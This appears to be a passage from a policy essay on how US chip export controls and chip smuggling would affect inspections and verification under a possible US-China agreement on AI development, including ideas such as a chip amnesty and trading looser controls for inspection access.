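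Under the race model, inspections that revealed how close the two sides were could make both hurry. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that each side was keeping to the limits without revealing how good its AI models were. Counting chips would reveal less than examining the models. An enforceable agreement could also reduce the danger by binding both sides to a safety level, which the teams in the race model have no way to do.

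Chip controls help with verification in some ways. They keep the number of advanced chips in China lower, create records of who bought them and give manufacturers a reason to build in location checks. Because few companies can make the best chips, a joint inspectorate could also count most of those chips as they left the factory.

But the controls also encourage Chinese companies to hide what they have. Smugglers keep chips out of both governments' customs records, and a company that admitted having them would expose its suppliers to prosecution. If the roughly 50,000 chips in the Supermicro case alone were in one place and performed like H100s, they could carry out 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the abandoned AI diffusion rule, in about two months. Any serious agreement might therefore include an amnesty for chips that companies declare.

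The controls also move computing power to places that are harder for Americans to inspect. Huawei's chips don't appear in any American company's sales records, and the remote access rule of November 2026 may push Chinese developers to train in China instead of Malaysia, where outside inspectors would be more likely to get access.

Washington could also offer to relax some controls in return for inspections. For a Chinese company that cannot get enough chips, a legal supply might be worth the intrusion. This would conflict with Amodei's wish to keep export controls tight. Renting out computing power under inspection would carry less risk than selling chips, because the owner could switch it off if the deal collapsed.
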